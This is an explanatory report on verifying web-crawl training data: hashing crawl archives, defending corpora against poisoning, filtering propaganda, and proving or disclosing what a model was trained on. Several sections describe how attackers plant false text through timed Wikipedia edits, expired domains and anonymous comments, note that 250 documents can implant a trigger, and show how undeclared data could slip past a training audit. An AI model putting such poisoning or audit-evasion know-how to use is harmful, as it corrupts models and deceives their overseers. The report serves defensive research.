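A new timestamp can't reveal an earlier edit. If somebody changed the *Courier*'s report in 2023, a hash from 2026 could only show whether the false version had changed since then. To check for edits made before the hash, people have to rely on surviving independent copies. An old download of a crawl release is the best, because its hashes can be compared directly with those of the current copy. An old copy of Common Crawl's index could also help, since the index lists a digest for each capture.

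Downloaded copies of training corpora such as C4 can also serve as evidence. These corpora contain text from the pages but not the pages' code, so their hashes will not match those of the archived pages. A checker could instead extract the text from an archived page in the same way and compare it with the text in the corpus.

### Lawful deletion

A system that detects every change also detects lawful ones. If Common Crawl deleted the dye works' press release from a WARC file, the hash of the whole file would no longer match the one from 2021, and someone comparing the two could not tell whether Common Crawl had removed one page on request or rewritten others as well. This is the strongest version of Common Crawl's argument that editing a published file would break its integrity.

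A hash tree built from individual pages avoids the problem. In the four-page example, the operator could erase the press release but keep its hash, 42. The proof for the *Courier*'s report needs only the hashes 42 and 66, so it still produces the root, 93. The operator could add a signed note with the date and reason for the deletion. An auditor would see that a page was missing and that the others had not changed. When Common Crawl described its blockchain plan in 2025, it did not specify whether the hashes would cover whole files or single pages.

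Keeping the hash of a deleted page can cause a privacy problem. Someone who knew all of the page's text except a telephone number could hash the page with every possible number until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each page before hashing it and erasing that number along with the page. But then someone with a private copy could not prove that the page had been in the crawl unless they had also kept the random number. If a court ordered the deletion of the *Courier*'s report, the operator's decision to add random numbers or not would determine whether readers with copies could still prove what the newspaper had published.

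Networks that repair their copies need a separate rule for deletions. If one library in a LOCKSS network removed a page on its own, the next poll could lead the network to treat the missing page as damage and restore it from another library. The libraries would have to agree on the deletion and carry it out together, which gives each a chance to question the request.

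## Checking sources when a training corpus is built

A hash cannot show whether a page was true when the crawler received it, so anyone who builds a corpus still has to decide which text to trust. Researchers have proposed defences for almost every stage of the work, from downloading the data to keeping records after training, but have tested only a few.

### Hashes for lists of links

Anyone who buys an expired domain can change what users of a link-based dataset download from it. Distributing the content with the links would solve the problem, but Carlini and colleagues explain that storage costs, privacy and copyright often rule this out. They recommend instead publishing a hash of each item so that the download program can discard anything that has changed. Several image collections have adopted this approach.

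Checking hashes catches every replacement made after the list's maker hashed the original. It misses anything that was malicious from the start, and it works only if people do it. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already included hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them.

Hashes take little processing power to compute, and the main drawback of checking them is lost data. A site may compress a picture again, crop it or upload a sharper version, and each of these harmless changes produces a new hash. When the researchers downloaded the 2018 collection again in 2023, a strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. A perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a malicious picture that still matches.

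Users also have to trust whoever publishes the list. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording the addresses and hashes in a public log, like the existing logs of certificates for secure websites. A dishonest publisher or an intruder who gave one user a different list would then leave evidence.

### Wikipedia snapshots that are harder to time

If Wikipedia's snapshot program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to guess when to edit an article. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a bad edit would be online for about a tenth of the copying period (2.5/24). Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that random order would protect about 90% of articles.

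It is hard to know how much this would help. The same researchers estimated that only 6.5% of well-timed edits would have got into the old, predictable snapshots, less than the 10% that would get past the defence. This does not show that random order would make matters worse, because the 6.5% rests on deliberately cautious assumptions and the 10% on a simple average. An attacker could also repeat an edit each time a volunteer removed it.

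The researchers consider a delay more thorough. Wikimedia could copy an article, wait a day and then apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers undo in time from 50% to 90%, cutting the amount left in the snapshot by 80%. Only trusted editors' changes would count, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text. The snapshot would be a day older, and someone would have to decide which editors to trust.

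### The same page in several crawl releases

Neither defence works for Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare pages with, it has no editors who review changes, and a page may legitimately change by any amount. Graf and colleagues propose comparing captures of a page from different releases and treating pages with newly added comments as riskier. They have not tested this, but a small example shows how it might work.

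Suppose four crawl releases captured the *Courier*'s report on the dye works. In 2022 the newspaper corrected a mistake about how long the managers had kept silent. Later, somebody working for the company posted a false comment under the article.

| Sentence on the page | April 2021 | November 2021 | June 2022 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dye works leaked solvent into the river | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
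| Its managers kept silent for a month | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Correction: they kept silent for 19 days | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comment: an inquiry has cleared the dye works | No | No | No | Yes |

A program that flags every sentence missing from the first capture will flag both the planted comment and the correction. If the developer deletes both and keeps the 2021 version, the model learns the wrong figure, but keeping the 2023 version gives it the false comment along with the right figure.

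A stricter rule could accept a new sentence only after it has appeared in two captures in a row. The correction would then pass and the comment would not, although the comment would also pass if it was still there at the next capture. The rule therefore mainly catches text that somebody soon removes. The developer could also check whether a new sentence is in the article or the comment section. That would distinguish the correction from the comment, but it wouldn't help if the dye works had bought the newspaper's domain and rewritten the article.

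The comparison is impossible for a page with only one capture, and about a third of the pages in the August 2026 release came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If a tenth of the roughly 70 million pages with comment sections in a release had gained a comment since the previous capture, the program would flag seven million pages. The attacker in Graf and colleagues' example needs only about 6,300 comments, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. Nobody could check that many flags by hand, so the developer would have to discard new comments or give them less weight without knowing which ones the attacker had posted.

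The comparison also has to happen before deduplication deletes the older versions. For *Olmo 3*, this would have meant working with 38.8 billion documents instead of the 9.7 billion left afterwards.

### Comments and limits per source

Graf and colleagues also suggest that extraction programs could remove comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. Removing them would stop the attack wherever the program recognised the comment section. Developers who start from Common Crawl's plain-text WET files could not recognise these sections reliably, because the signs of comment software are in a page's code.

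This would discard genuine comments too, perhaps including one from a former worker at the dye works describing the leak. Comments are also a source of informal language, which quality filters already tend to remove.

The researchers' other proposal is to give less weight to the whole of any page that lets visitors post without an account. This seems worse, because an open comment box would reduce the weight given to the *Courier*'s own report.

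Site owners could do some of this work. Among the comment pages the researchers counted, 79% of those that accepted comments without an account used WordPress, whose default settings allow anonymous comments. If WordPress changed that default, it would be harder for attackers to reach every developer's corpus at once, but also harder for readers to comment.

A developer could also limit how many documents any one site contributes. This would restrict the Pravda network's English site, but not comments spread over thousands of sites or Chinese state text copied onto unrelated ones. It would also discard useful text in languages with few pages. FineWeb-2 has about 166,000 pages in Uyghur, so a limit of 1% per site would keep at most about 1,660 pages from even the best site.

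Carlini and colleagues mention another option, trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control more sites. This rule would give the wrong result for Aldmere. The environment ministry's statement that the river was safe appeared on forty other sites, but only the *Courier* reported the leak, so a developer who required three sources would keep the statement and discard the report. Nobody appears to have tested either rule as a defence for a text corpus.

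### TildeOpen's filter for Russian propaganda

Some developers completely remove sources they distrust. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe an open 30-billion-parameter model that Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained for 34 European languages. They were concerned that Russian state-controlled media fill the public web with propaganda and that language models learn falsehoods from it.

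The corpus builders first excluded blacklisted websites, including sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They discarded the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

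The method requires few resources and no fact-checkers, and it can catch propaganda on sites that aren't on any blacklist. But knowing a document's subject isn't enough to tell who wrote it or whether it is true. The discarded clusters could have included an exiled journalist's report on the war, a memoir of the siege of Leningrad and an advice page for gay teenagers. The developers applied the topic filter only to Russian text, so a translation of the same propaganda would stay in the corpus unless it came from a blacklisted site.

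The main objection is that the developer decides what counts as history. Tilde decided that its model should learn much less history from Russian texts, whatever those texts said. One reply is that every developer makes such choices, as when C4's word list removed many harmless pages about gay people, and that Tilde at least described its filter openly. This fairly defends Tilde's honesty but not the filter, since a person who asks the model about the war in Russian is unlikely to have read the paper.

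It is also unclear whether the filter worked. The paper uses five benchmarks to compare TildeOpen with other companies' models on grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge. To measure the filter's effect, the developers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the discarded text and one without, and ask both about the war.

A narrower filter might do less damage. A developer could collect Russian state articles, search the corpus for copies of them, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state articles, and remove only those copies. Independent writing on the same subjects would stay in the corpus. This would take more work and would miss propaganda in new wording.

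### Lists of training data

Some false text will get past any filter, so it helps to know exactly what a model learned from. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes an early form of training manifest, a signed record of the data used. The developer puts hashes of the data, its order during training and the details of the procedure into a hash tree, then signs the root.

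The record would be small. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the 3.15 billion web documents in *Olmo 3*'s final mix would take about 101 gigabytes. But the developer could use the hashes only to check whether the mix included an exact text. To find everything from one site, the developer would also need to record each document's address, crawl release and capture date.

A signature doesn't prove that the list is complete. Under the 2020 proposal, a sceptic would repeat the training and check whether it produced the same model. This would take as much computation as the original training, and two runs rarely produce exactly the same large model because of small differences between computer chips.

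### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

A manifest helps someone who already suspects a source. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from a model's answer and searches the training data for matching passages. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. A program can find a phrase in this index by repeatedly halving the range it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. OLMoTrace finds the longest runs of words in a model's answer that also occur in the corpus, and keeps those that are long or contain unusual words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run and ranks the documents by relevance. For web pages, the user can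 usually see the original address. The system runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, which is affordable for a developer but not for most readers.

OLMoTrace's main weakness is that it finds only exact matches. If the *Courier* wrote that the works "leaked solvent" and the model answers that chemicals escaped from the plant, the tool may find nothing useful. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method's.

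Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from many other pages. The tool also needs the complete training data, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers publish their corpora or run the search for them.

### Proving what a model was trained on

Outsiders may not believe a developer's own list of its training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor which data produced a model. In the paper's version, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). The auditor then repeats a few short stretches of training. Models briefly memorise recent text, so the auditor also tests whether each checkpoint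 is unusually good at predicting the text it was supposedly just trained on.

These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but the auditor has to see the developer's confidential data. They will also almost certainly miss a false claim about only a few documents, and 250 documents can be enough to plant a trigger.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a stricter system. At every training step, the software records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the model's parameters. It also repeats a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. Anyone can later use the record to check whether a particular text was in the training data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

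In their tests the software repeated 1% of the steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of selection, the chance of catching a developer who falsified k steps is

1 − 0.99^k.

A developer who hid 250 undeclared documents in 250 different steps would have a 92% chance of being caught. The researchers also spread the undeclared text evenly in their tests. But one step of TildeOpen's training covered about 4.7 million tokens, more than enough for all 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. If a developer put them all into a single step, the chance of detection would be only 1%, although concentrating them might affect the model differently. The practical version of the system also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the recording software.

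Both systems guard against dishonest developers, but they don't protect against false sources. A developer who unknowingly trained on the dye works' comment and declared it would pass every check.

### The summaries that EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

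How much the public learns about a website's use in training depends on who crawled it. Under the template, a developer that runs its own crawler must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. If its crawl covered as many domains as Common Crawl's August 2026 release, the list would contain 3.3 million domains and might well include a local newspaper with thousands of articles. If the developer took the same articles from Common Crawl, it would only have to name that dataset and link to it. For licensed material, it only has to state whether it has licences and which types of media they cover, such as text or images.

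Developers don't have to list individual works or the proportions of different sources in the summary, and they only have to report the size of their text data as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used a domain that isn't on the list. These limits protect trade secrets, and the law is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights. The *Courier* could use a summary to start asking questions about copyright, but the summary isn't detailed enough for anyone to find a poisoned page.

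Developers were slow to comply. An exhaustive search reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The Commission could not yet penalise anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It first used its new powers that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

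California has a similar law, AB 2013, which also requires only general summaries. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has asked a federal appeals court to block enforcement against it, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

### Learning years later that a source was false

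Suppose a court finds in 2030 that the dye works ran a website of invented inquiry reports, and the site's pages have been in a developer's corpus since 2024. With a good manifest, the developer can list every document from the site and every model trained on them. Searching for distinctive sentences would then find exact copies on other sites, but not paraphrases.

The developer then needs to find out whether the models learned the claim. Asking them directly whether an inquiry cleared the dye works isn't enough, since Tian and Rizoiu found that false facts can affect answers that never repeat them. The developer should also ask about the river, the company and pollution in the region.

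Removing the pages from the corpus is easy and protects the next model. The developer could also publish a dated list of withdrawn documents, much like Common Crawl's opt-out registry, but people who have already downloaded the corpus would each have to delete those documents from their own copies.

An existing model is harder to repair. The developer can give it the court's findings through a search tool, but this helps only when the tool retrieves them. Further training on accurate documents would probably correct the direct answers but might leave some of the indirect effects. The surest remedy is to retrain from scratch without the false pages.

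Saved checkpoints could sometimes reduce the amount of retraining, but they would help little against a campaign that planted many pages. If the manifest records the order of the data, the developer can resume from the last checkpoint before the first false page. With k false pages at random points in the training data, the first appears on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through. The developer could therefore keep, on average, half of the original training if there was one false page, a tenth if there were nine, and about 0.4% if there were 250.

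Most developers would not retrain a large model because of one false claim about a river in Aldmere. They would more likely correct the model's direct answers and leave the pages out of the next training corpus. They should still keep a private copy of what they remove, with the date and the reason, in case an appeal court decides that the inquiry reports were genuine.
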